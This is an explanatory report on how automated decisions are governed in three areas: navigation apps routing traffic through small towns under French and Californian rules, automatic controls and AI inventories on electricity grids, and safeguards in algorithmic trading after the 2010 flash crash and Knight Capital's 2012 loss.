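Local authorities can use the feedback loop to divert traffic by slowing cars down. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections to do this. Jane Macfarlane, who directs a transport research centre there, told Communications of the ACM that the lower speeds then enter the apps' data and make the streets less attractive as shortcuts. French towns use chicanes, which make drivers weave, or cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour.

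A lower speed limit works only if drivers obey it. Matthieu Casanova, a volunteer who has edited Waze's map since 2010, told AlgorithmWatch that the app finds the fastest route using the speeds people actually drive, not the legal limits. A new sign by itself may therefore change nothing in the app.

Even a real slowdown on a shortcut deters drivers only when the shortcut would save them little time. A two-kilometre shortcut takes 2.4 minutes at 50 kilometres an hour and 4 minutes at 30. The extra 1.6 minutes will deter drivers who would have saved one minute, but not when a crash has blocked the main road for half an hour. Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway in western France, tried traffic calming and still gets cars and heavy trucks through its centre whenever the expressway slows. Its mayor, Yves Orgebin, said he had tried to contact some of the app companies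 without success.

Closures are stronger in theory, but as Leonia found, they depend heavily on a higher authority's consent. Turn bans can also need that consent, because a ban on turning off a state highway affects the highway.

### Sharing data

Some harmful routing comes from map errors, which better data can correct. Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people near Paris, has the world's second-largest wholesale food market, and one of the town's crossroads jammed every morning. The mayor called Christophe Lautier, a volunteer who manages Waze's relations with French communities. Together they found that the app's map misclassified some streets and did not account for a new bypass. Six months later, a councillor said that some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw no change.

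Through the Waze for Cities programme, towns report roadworks and events to Waze and receive data on speeds, accidents and potholes. But small towns rarely have the staff for this, as the Rungis councillor pointed out, and the company remains free to decide what to do with a complaint. Connecticut state legislator Mitch Bolinsky thinks the state's transport department should deal with the apps on behalf of all 169 municipalities. That would also make it harder for one town to protect itself by redirecting traffic to its neighbour.

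European rules go further by making some data sharing compulsory. EU Regulation 2022/670 governs real-time traffic information. The French Ministry for Spatial Planning and Decentralisation's *Decree on traffic and road safety data and information*, a draft for applying the regulation in France, would require navigation service providers, among others, to supply data. Public road managers could obtain the companies' data on road conditions and live traffic through a national access point when this helps provide compatible and continuous traffic information. Some of the obligations cover every public road. The rest start with motorways and the main trans-European roads and extend to other roads in January 2028, so information about the streets harmed by diversions comes last.

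A later draft from the French Ministry of Spatial Planning and Decentralisation, the *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code*, would have the national transport regulator check compliance. Companies would send the regulator a declaration every January, and the regulator could demand unrestricted access to the data the rules cover. Neither draft limits the routes an app may propose. A road manager would have more information about traffic on a side street but would still have to ask the company to redirect it.

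France has also tried to give local transport authorities data on people's trips. Article 109 of its climate law of August 2021 created a right to this data, but a report from the Assemblée nationale in early 2023 found that the right was not yet in effect. EU privacy law requires users' consent for data collected through trackers, even when the data are anonymous, and officials feared that many people would refuse, making the data unrepresentative. The local authorities also had trouble saying which data they needed.

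The 2024 draft *Décret relatif aux conditions d’application de l’article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, from the Ministère du partenariat avec les territoires et de la décentralisation, lists what the data would include: times, positions, directions, speeds, the mode of transport and an identifier for each trip. The companies would first have to anonymise all of this irreversibly, and could seek payment for the cost. With detailed enough traces, an analyst could see whether cars leave a highway, cross a town and rejoin the highway beyond the jam, which is the kind of evidence Leonia lacked. But anonymisation may remove that detail. The draft also ties requests to the law's purposes, such as promoting alternatives to the car, so a mayor who wanted to check an app's detours might not qualify.

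### What French law requires of the apps

Another part of the same climate law, Article 122, places duties on the apps themselves. They must

- show the traffic restrictions in low-emission zones;
- not favour only the use of private cars, or the mass use of secondary roads that were not designed for heavy through traffic;
- rank the routes they suggest by environmental impact;
- inform users of restrictions on heavy goods vehicles.

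Decree 2022-1119 of 3 August 2022 requires navigation apps to show the greenhouse gas emissions of each route with the search results, without any action by the user, and to make them as easy to find as the travel time. The apps may put figures for nitrogen oxides and fine particles behind a link. They must also display messages such as a suggestion to walk or cycle on short trips. These requirements inform drivers but leave them free to take the fastest route.

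The rule on secondary roads is the one that could help a town like Tremuson, but its wording is weaker in the decree than in the law. The law forbids apps to favour the mass use of these roads. The decree requires only that they "s'efforcent", or endeavour, to propose a route that avoids such use, so a company could argue that it tried. This provision also sets no threshold for mass use, and a single company may not know how much traffic the other apps are sending. In 2022 Waze had 1.3 million daily users in France, Google Maps 2.2 million and Apple's app 1.2 million. If each sent 200 cars an hour through a village, the village would get 600.

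To use the rule, the local authority in charge of traffic classifies a road as secondary, and the classification goes into BD TOPO, a national map database. The apps must then take the classification into account, except during certain events on the main network, which the government lists as closures, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic measures and weather that affects the road surface or visibility. Ordinary rush-hour congestion is not on the list, so the rule should apply to a shortcut that drivers use every day to avoid it. The rule would have helped Hall Lane much less, because crashes on the interstate caused the worst surges there.

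In May 2023, the member of parliament Dominique Potier complained in a written question, *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, that navigation services were still sending goods traffic past schools and through narrow streets nine months after the decree. He asked how the government would make the decree effective. The government replied in October that the mapping institute was still planning the portal through which towns would edit BD TOPO, and that DiaLog, a database of restrictions on heavy vehicles, was still in development. Truck navigation services had been required to follow those restrictions since March. Authorities would eventually be able to see which rules an app had taken in and to report omissions, after a waiting period that the government had yet to set. The government did not mention a fine or name a company that had broken the rules.

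The decree is closer to a requirement to consult a map than to the ban on shortcuts it is sometimes called. Much of that map was missing in the decree's first year.

### California's bill becomes a study

A direct limit on routing would bar apps from suggesting certain streets. In Connecticut, Bolinsky introduced a bill, HB 5071, to stop apps from proposing routes that "detour heavy motor vehicle traffic from commuter routes onto local roads". "Heavy motor vehicle traffic" could mean heavy vehicles or a large number of ordinary cars, and Bolinsky mentions both in arguing for the bill. The bill was still in committee when Communications of the ACM reported on it.

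Macfarlane considers such a rule harder to carry out than it sounds, because the software has to calculate routes while people are driving, which leaves little time for anything else. Her colleague Ismaeel Babur adds that an app would need to determine why someone is using a street, since residents and couriers have good reasons to be there. These difficulties are real for a rule about drivers' purposes, but a list of excluded streets is simpler. The apps marked Leonia's streets as off-limits within months, and Google deliberately penalised selected road segments in its ten-city experiment. Because users enter their destinations, an app could still guide them to an address on a listed street.

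California came close to considering a rule about navigation apps and "slow streets", where a city has chosen to discourage through traffic. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's Assembly Bill 2015 was still called "Navigation programs: slow streets" in early April 2026, according to LegiList's *AB 2015* (2026). Wicks wanted to let cities with lawful slow-street programmes require Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze to leave those streets out of their routes. She argued that a city could restrict traffic on a street while the apps kept sending drivers there, and that "locally elected governments, not algorithms" should decide how people use neighbourhood streets.

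On 14 April, amendments to the bill replaced the power to exclude streets with a study. The California State Assembly's *AB 2015* (2026), the analysis members received before the floor vote, summarises the study but still prints Wicks's statement about that power. This may be why some accounts of the bill describe a rule that California never adopted.

In April, the bill called for a comprehensive study by January 2028. Caltrans, the state transport department, warned that the cost would be significant, that the deadline was tight and that it had no staff to do the work. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2015* (2026) reproduces, requires only a pilot study in a single region by 1 January 2029. The governor signed the bill on 14 September 2026, and it is now Chapter 207 of that year's statutes.

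Caltrans must study how far the apps shift congestion from highways to local streets and how the extra traffic affects road surfaces, maintenance costs and safety, including collisions and near misses. It must also examine whether that traffic delays police, fire and ambulance services. Google reported a narrower range of effects from its own experiment. Caltrans must also recommend policies, which may include data sharing, a framework for apps to respect local traffic rules, and standards that put safety and lower emissions ahead of small time savings.

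Streets for All, the group that sponsored the bill, supported the study as a way to get data for future decisions. The legislature's analyses list no organised opponents, although 12 Assembly members voted against the final version and 61 voted for it. The best case for the apps appears in the background material, where California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026) cites a 2020 report from the London School of Economics that credits navigation systems with saving 175 million hours of travel and $4.72 billion a year nationally. It also cites a Berkeley study in which traffic flowed best when 30 to 60% of drivers followed live routing. These findings are a good reason not to discourage people from using the apps, but they describe traffic as a whole, so they provide little evidence about slow streets.

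The study's greatest weakness is its limited access to evidence. The law does not require the app companies to give Caltrans anything, though Caltrans may recommend data sharing at the end. Without the companies' routing records, its researchers will have to work out from traffic counts which cars the apps diverted. Leonia and New Jersey's transport department could not agree on that even for one borough. Caltrans could reduce the problem by choosing a region whose cities already have good counters on local streets.

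### Residents who try to mislead the apps

Rather than wait for a law, some residents have reported nonexistent crashes or jams to the app, hoping it would send drivers elsewhere. False reports are a weak defence because the company can compare them with data from the phones of people driving down the street, which still show normal speeds. They can also do harm if drivers or emergency services come to distrust real reports.

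Bogdan Kulynych, Seda Gürses and other computer scientists have proposed a more systematic version, which they call protective optimization technologies. These tools let people affected by a system counteract its harms from outside, without the operator's cooperation. For a town, such a tool might calculate which streets to slow down, and by how much, so that the app no longer finds a faster route through it. The town could then slow traffic on those streets, for example with flowerpots, or try to simulate the slowdown with false data. This gives people who never agreed to be part of the system's environment some influence over it, even without access to the algorithm.

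The main objection to towns adding time to their routes is that the cars go somewhere else. Suppose a jam has raised the highway trip to 20 minutes, while a shortcut through one town takes 14 minutes and a shortcut through the next town takes 16. If the first town adds three minutes to its route, the app will send drivers through the second. If the second town then adds two minutes, the app will send them back through the first. The contest ends only when both shortcuts take longer than the highway, which requires the first town to add more than six minutes and the second more than four. If the slowdowns are real, they also delay residents of both towns on their own trips. A town with engineers and money will do better than a poor one.

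Closures, speed cuts and lists of excluded streets can push traffic into neighbouring towns. Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some French towns hesitate to change their traffic plans too drastically for fear of harming the town next door. New Jersey law requires a town to notify its neighbours before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads, but the notice does not give them a veto.

Displacing traffic is sometimes worthwhile. Moving 600 vehicles from Hall Lane to a state road is an improvement if the state road can carry them, but moving them to another country lane is not. Someone responsible for both roads has to make that judgement, and a single town, a group of residents or a navigation company is badly placed to do it. Connecticut's regional council made it in 2011 for the roads around Interstate 84, but the state still has no rule requiring the apps to use the result.

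## How are automated decisions on the electricity grid overseen?

Electricity companies have less freedom than navigation companies to decide how their automated systems behave. In North America, owners of certain automatic grid controls may not switch them on until another body has approved the design. This approval process suits equipment that responds to a known fault in a fixed way, but it is much less suited to software that learns from data. State regulators have only begun to ask utilities where they use such software.

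### How a grid stays in balance

A power grid stores almost no energy, so generators must produce what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, they slow down, and the grid's frequency falls below its standard value of 60 cycles a second in North America or 50 in Europe. Software does much of the balancing. Forecasting models estimate demand and the output of wind and solar plants for the coming hours and the next day, and control-room staff can question the next day's forecast. Every few minutes, dispatch software calculates the cheapest mix of power plants that can meet demand without overloading a line. Controllers at the plants correct small changes in frequency within seconds, while other equipment keeps the voltage in a safe range at each point on the network. Protective relays detect faults and open circuit breakers in a fraction of a second, before staff can intervene.

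Physical laws govern most of the grid's behavior, but a utility can make a forecast of customer demand wrong by acting on it. Suppose a utility forecasts a peak of 10,000 megawatts and pays factories to use 300 megawatts less. If it retrains its model on the metered peak of 9,700 megawatts, the model may forecast a lower peak the next time. The utility may then stop the payments, and demand will reach 10,000 megawatts.

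### Approval before use

A remedial action scheme is an automatic response to a defined fault. Suppose a power plant sends 1,500 megawatts to a city over two lines, each able to carry 1,000. If one line fails, all the power moves to the other, which overheats and may fail as well. A scheme could detect the first failure and immediately disconnect 500 megawatts of generation, leaving the 1,000 that the second line can carry. Other plants would have to supply the 500 megawatts, but the city would still receive the other 1,000 from the original plant.

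The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, appears in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). The main reviewer of each scheme is the reliability coordinator, which monitors the grid across a wide area. A planning coordinator, which studies how the network will cope with future conditions, checks the scheme again later.

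| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owner starts, functionally changes or retires a scheme | Owner and reliability coordinator | The owner submits the design; the coordinator reviews it within four months; the owner resolves every reliability problem the coordinator finds |
| Every year | Reliability coordinator | Update a database of schemes |
| Within 120 days after a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should | Owner | Help analyse what happened |
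| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | Owner | Help write a corrective action plan and submit it |
| At least every five years | Planning coordinator | Evaluate the scheme again |
| At least every six years, or twelve for schemes that could do only limited damage | Owner | Help test that the scheme works |

The coordinator and the owner can agree on a different schedule for the first review and for the analysis after an event. The coordinator may ask other organisations to join the first review, but they have no vote on approval.

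The five-year evaluation covers malfunctions as well as correct operation. In the example, if a faulty sensor makes the scheme disconnect 500 megawatts while both lines are working, the rest of the grid must remain stable, with voltages and line loads within their limits. The grid must also meet the planning standards if one component of the scheme fails when the city needs it. Owners often meet this second requirement by installing duplicate equipment.

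The planning coordinator must also look for harmful interactions with other automatic equipment. Suppose a second scheme monitors the same line and also disconnects 500 megawatts when the line fails. Each scheme passes a test by itself, but together they remove 1,000 megawatts and cut the city's supply to a third. The owner of one scheme could easily miss this, so it makes sense to give the job to someone who can see both.

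After a real event, the scheme's owner must analyze whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had any unintended effect on the grid. The owner must do this even if the scheme appears to have worked. Investigating only obvious failures would miss a scheme that protected a line but caused problems elsewhere.

One weakness of the procedure is that the owner takes part in judging its own scheme, and must send the coordinator the results only if the analysis finds a deficiency. The procedure is also slow. The standard allows 120 days for the analysis and six months for the plan, so almost ten months can pass between a misoperation and a written plan to fix it. The owner must then carry out the plan, but the standard sets no deadline for finishing and doesn't itself require the owner to switch the scheme off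 in the meantime.

### When the software learns

Utilities already use deep learning, a form of machine learning, to forecast demand and weather and to coordinate small generators and batteries, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. PRC-012-2 does not cover demand forecasts, because they are not automatic responses to defined faults. But a utility might want to replace the 500-megawatt scheme with a learning system. Power lines can carry more power in cold weather, so software that had learned this could disconnect fewer megawatts of generation on a winter night.

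The standard would make frequent retraining difficult. A change to a scheme's logic requires a new review unless it only corrects an error. If the utility retrained the model every week and each version behaved differently, each would arguably need approval. By the end of a four-month review, the utility would have trained about 17 later versions. It could instead freeze the approved model and submit a new one once a year. The utility would lose little by doing this if conditions on the line change slowly, but more if it chose a learning system to keep up with rapid change.

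Testing for mistakes would also be harder. A fixed scheme has a known trigger and a known action, so engineers can calculate what happens if it acts at the wrong time. The learning system might disconnect any amount, in circumstances that nobody listed. A separate device could cap the amount at 500 megawatts, which would keep the worst case for accidental operation the same as before. The cap would not stop the model from disconnecting too little, such as 200 megawatts when the line needs 500.

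Other NERC rules apply to software outside remedial action schemes. According to a law firm's overview for power generators, published by Mondaq (2026), NERC's cybersecurity standards require controls on access and changes to any system connected to critical grid equipment. Companies may struggle to meet these standards if they update a model often or let it run with little supervision. The overview leaves open whether NERC's enforcement would treat an AI-driven decision that breaks a reliability rule the same way as an employee's. But NERC can already penalise unintentional violations, so blaming the model may not protect a company. NERC also considers whether the company reported the problem, cooperated and had a compliance programme.

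*Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an opinion article in the engineering magazine EEPower, predicts that federal agreement on AI in grid operations will take years. Its main proposal is that a person must have authority over any action that changes the state of the grid, and that a tamper-proof log must record each step. Software could still monitor the grid and make recommendations at full speed.

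The proposal allows an action to follow from either a human decision or a "human-approved protocol". Without the second option, it would prohibit protective relays, since nobody can approve a command in a twentieth of a second. What the proposal permits therefore depends largely on what counts as a protocol. An engineer who approves "disconnect 500 megawatts if this line fails" knows what she has agreed to, while one who approves a trained model knows only how it behaved in tests. A regulator that adopted the rule would need to say whether approving a model is enough, and for which actions.

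### A simulated grid with AI-equipped operators

PRC-012-2 requires checks for interactions between schemes that engineers can list. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at the US policy institute RAND studied what might happen if many companies on one grid used AI to make their own decisions. They adapted an existing game-theory model with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, choose how much demand to serve and gain from serving more. Every player also incurs a heavy penalty when total production and consumption don't match. A single score for the whole grid combines the benefits, the costs and this penalty.

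At each step, the simulation picks a player at random and lets it change its plan, unless a communications failure has cut it off. The player then chooses an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

Here u(a) is the player's payoff from the action, given everyone else's current plans, and the sum runs over all the actions the player can consider. A higher T makes the player favour better actions more strongly. With only two options, and T × u lower by 5 for the worse one, the player would still choose the worse one about once in 150 turns.

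Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might give a player, one at a time. AI-equipped players could

- consider every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current plan;
- change their plans more often;
- lose their connection half as often;
- choose the best available action more reliably.

The researchers increased the number of AI-equipped players in stages, from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each. At each stage they ran the simulation 50 times, for 1,000 steps each.

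Only the first advantage made the grid less efficient. With three AI-equipped players of each kind, the score rose quickly to its highest level and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it tended to rise even faster, but more runs later fell into a much worse state and stayed there. Tapia and colleagues identify three conditions behind the fall: AI-equipped players can take any action, a large share of players have the technology, and there is some chance of an inefficient decision.

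When a player can make only small changes, its mistakes are small and the next player can usually compensate. But a player free to choose any level of output can make a very large mistake, and the next player may be unable to correct it or may add a mistake of its own. A generator, for example, has a limited ability to correct an aggregator's error.

Restricting the AI-equipped players to small changes prevented the collapse, but the runs scored worse than the most successful unrestricted ones. The best possible score in the model is near zero. The restricted runs settled at about −970,000, while the most successful groups of unrestricted runs ended at an average of about −15,000 and the bad state was around −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a looser limit might do better, but they did not look for the best one.

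The simulation is weak evidence about real grids. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. In their version, every player could consider every action, and some runs fell into the bad state before the researchers had introduced any difference between AI and human players. The danger therefore comes from letting players make large changes, whether or not they use AI, and the human players are safe because the simulation assumes that people consider only small changes. The simulation also leaves out overloaded lines and failing substations, so it cannot represent a blackout that spreads.

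Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or confining AI to less critical positions, but they simulated neither measure. Their results support the narrower precautions of limiting how far an automated system can change its output in one step and, before most companies adopt similar systems, studying what happens when many do.

### Reconstructing the Iberian blackout

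On 28 April 2025, conventional automatic equipment helped bring down the whole grid of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up an expert panel with members from grid operators and regulators. The panel's factual report, published that October, reconstructs the collapse second by second.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings, partly by changing how power flowed between Spain and its neighbours, but their measures also raised the voltage. Shortly before 12:33, power plants in southern Spain started to disconnect. Less than half a minute later, Spain and Portugal had lost power.

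The plants' disconnection made the original problem worse. Many generators help to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. When such a plant disconnects because the voltage is too high, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises further. The next plant may then reach its own limit. Many of Spain's renewable plants were also set to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the rising voltage.

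As more plants disconnected, the grid ran short of power and its frequency fell. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard emergency measure for low frequency. But lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages, so cutting off customers can worsen an overvoltage. The systems worked as programmed but could not stop the collapse. A relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage protects that plant from damage, but testing the relay alone would not show what happens when dozens of plants disconnect within seconds.

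A public inquiry can establish much about such a chain of events. Recorders around the grid timestamp their measurements precisely, so investigators can tell which plant disconnected first and what the voltage was at that moment. A conventional relay has a fixed setting, which investigators can compare with the recorded voltage to see whether the relay should have acted. They can also test their explanation by simulating the grid with a different setting. But these methods depend on the records, and the panel had too little data from some plants to explain why they disconnected.

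If a learning system had controlled one of those plants, investigators would have needed the exact version of the model, all its inputs and the command it issued, as well as the voltage and a setting. In October 2026, an expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and no survey of utilities supports it. A regulator could test a utility inexpensively by picking one of its automated decisions from the previous month and asking the utility to reproduce it.

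### State regulators ask for inventories

In the United States, the state commissions that regulate local utilities know little about the AI those utilities use. As of August 2026, no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry.

The Arizona Corporation Commission began an inquiry on 24 March 2026 to explore how AI could deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, according to its *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026). The commission asked electricity, gas and larger water utilities how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and planned a workshop for October. It regulates these companies' prices as well as their service, so its inquiry also has to cover whether customers should pay for AI systems through their bills.

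On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against widely accepted frameworks for AI governance. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), the utilities will report twice a year, and the commission will use the information to decide what further regulation is needed.

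The New York order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this covers much ordinary dispatch software and perhaps remedial action schemes. A utility could also read it narrowly and list only products that suppliers sell as AI, so two similar utilities might file inventories of very different lengths. The broad reading would be more useful for oversight, because conventional software can create the same feedback loops as a learning system, but it could make the few systems that can move power hard to find among hundreds of others.

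Most of the uses of AI that utilities have made public so far do not directly control grid equipment such as circuit breakers. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for large customers. An error in GridCARE could have wider consequences than a poor answer to a customer, because it might lead National Grid to connect more demand than the network can safely supply.

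An inventory of AI systems would be more useful if it recorded what each system can do. EEPower points out that a faulty demand forecast leads to a bad purchasing decision, while a faulty grid-balancing program can issue a bad command in real time. For each system, a regulator needs to know whether it can change the state of the grid, who can overrule it, how often its supplier updates it and what takes over if it stops. EEPower suspects that many utilities run more AI than their managers realise, because it comes inside suppliers' software and no single person is responsible for it.

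In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to investigate how utilities use AI. They cited statements about AI by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). Tong said his office knew utilities were using AI but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The petition requests details of each system, the degree of human oversight and the role of outside suppliers. It covers customer services, meters and maintenance technology in power plants.

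These proceedings rely on utilities to describe their own systems. A commission that receives a statement such as "staff review all recommendations" can't tell from it whether staff ever reject one. It could ask for the number of recommendations in the past six months, the number that staff changed and the outcome in each case. New York's utilities must report every six months, so the state's commission could add those questions to the next round without opening a new inquiry.

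## What does the regulation of automated trading show?

Financial regulators also rely on companies to describe their own software, but they can check those descriptions against detailed records of orders and trades. Automated trading raises the same problem as automated control of traffic and electricity, because trading programs change the prices they predict. A program that predicts a fall in a share's price may sell the share, which pushes the price down, and other programs then react to the lower price.

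Automated trading has failed in different ways in the United States. In the "flash crash" of 2010, programs at many firms together drove prices down. In 2012, a mistake at one firm, Knight Capital, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. The software that set off each failure followed simple, fixed rules.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary.

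The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Europe's debt crisis had already unsettled the markets, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

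The algorithm treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But the early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose software trades quickly and seldom holds much for long. They soon began reselling contracts, often to each other. If such firms pass 1,000 contracts around ten times, they add 10,000 to the trading volume, so the algorithm sells 900 more in the next minute, although nobody new has agreed to keep any. In 14 seconds that afternoon, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level.

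At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the remaining 40,000 over the next six minutes while prices rose. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself. The shortage of buyers before the pause also mattered.

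Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff wondered whether the data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. For some shares, the only bids and offers left were placeholders at absurd prices, which dealers had posted because they were formally required to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

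In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, leaving slower traders with a worse price.

The SEC and the exchanges responded with a trial "circuit breaker" for individual shares. If a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every US market. Older circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market, had not triggered that day. The SEC and the exchanges also set clearer rules for cancelling trades, since firms can be less willing to keep trading when they don't know which trades will stand.

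### Knight Capital's missed server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012.

Knight's order router split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

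When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending child orders after filling the parent order. A customer's order for 100 shares could lead Knight to buy 100 shares again and again. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

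Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit and the router wasn't connected to it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which let Power Peg run on those servers too.

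The SEC had already introduced a rule against this in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), six months after the flash crash. The rule, codified as *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must have sole authority over the financial controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the firm complies. Knight had judged itself compliant, and its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, although by mistake it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

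Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, limits and emergency procedures. It had already lost 38 times as much from the error, so a larger fine would have given it little more reason to prevent another. It needed a routine check that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Ten months before the error, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly trading on test data, and it fixed that fault without considering what else could send bad orders.

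US regulation later extended to the people who write trading software. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists 2015 guidance on supervising trading algorithms and a 2016 rule requiring people who design or significantly modify such algorithms to register.

### Layers of protection

The EU regulates algorithmic trading mainly through Article 17 of MiFID II, its directive on investment firms and markets (*Title II Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*). A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets out what firms must do (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016). The table also covers the trading halts that exchanges run.

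| Protection | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves the firm | Software blocks orders with extreme prices, values or sizes and caps the number of messages. A strategy that repeats too often stops until a designated person restarts it | Harmful orders within the limits |
| Testing before deployment | The firm tests away from the live market. A person chosen by senior management approves the release, and the firm sets limits on its first use | Unexpected reactions by other firms |
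| Monitoring | Alerts appear within five seconds of a problem | Damage done before staff respond |
| Kill function | The firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once | Completed trades |
| Annual self-assessment | Risk staff review the systems and test them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Faults the firm doesn't think to look for |
| Records | Regulators can demand details of strategies, limits and tests. High-frequency traders must keep a timed record of every order | Harm already under way |
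| Trading halts | The exchange stops trading after a sharp price move | Trading on markets that stay open |

Several layers would have helped Knight, but a kill function alone would not have saved it. Its orders were being filled throughout the 45 minutes, so cancelling the unfilled ones would still have left it with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. A limit on repeated executions could have stopped Power Peg much sooner. RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order, whereas Knight's staff could not quickly find the source of the positions they saw.

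A trading firm approves its own software, whereas the owner of a remedial action scheme on the North American grid needs another organisation's approval. The firm can therefore make changes quickly, but the limits have to work even when the person who approved the software was wrong.

RTS 6 accounts for the effect of trading on prices by requiring a firm to adjust its risk limits as the effect of its orders changes with prices and the number of willing buyers and sellers. Selling 1,000 contracts might hardly move the price on a calm morning but move it sharply when most buyers have left. The fund's algorithm in 2010 did not adjust for such changes.

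### What ESMA expects from firms

A flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022 led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but ran them in different ways, and not always robustly. In its announcement, ESMA (2026) said that national supervisors had differed in how they oversaw these controls, governance, testing and outsourcing.

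Firms disagreed about what counts as one trading strategy. Some treated trading in many products and markets as a single strategy, while others claimed to have thousands. Firms must test each strategy, so the definition affects how much they test. It also affects whether a supervisor can trace bad behaviour to its source. The briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective and produces observable behaviour.

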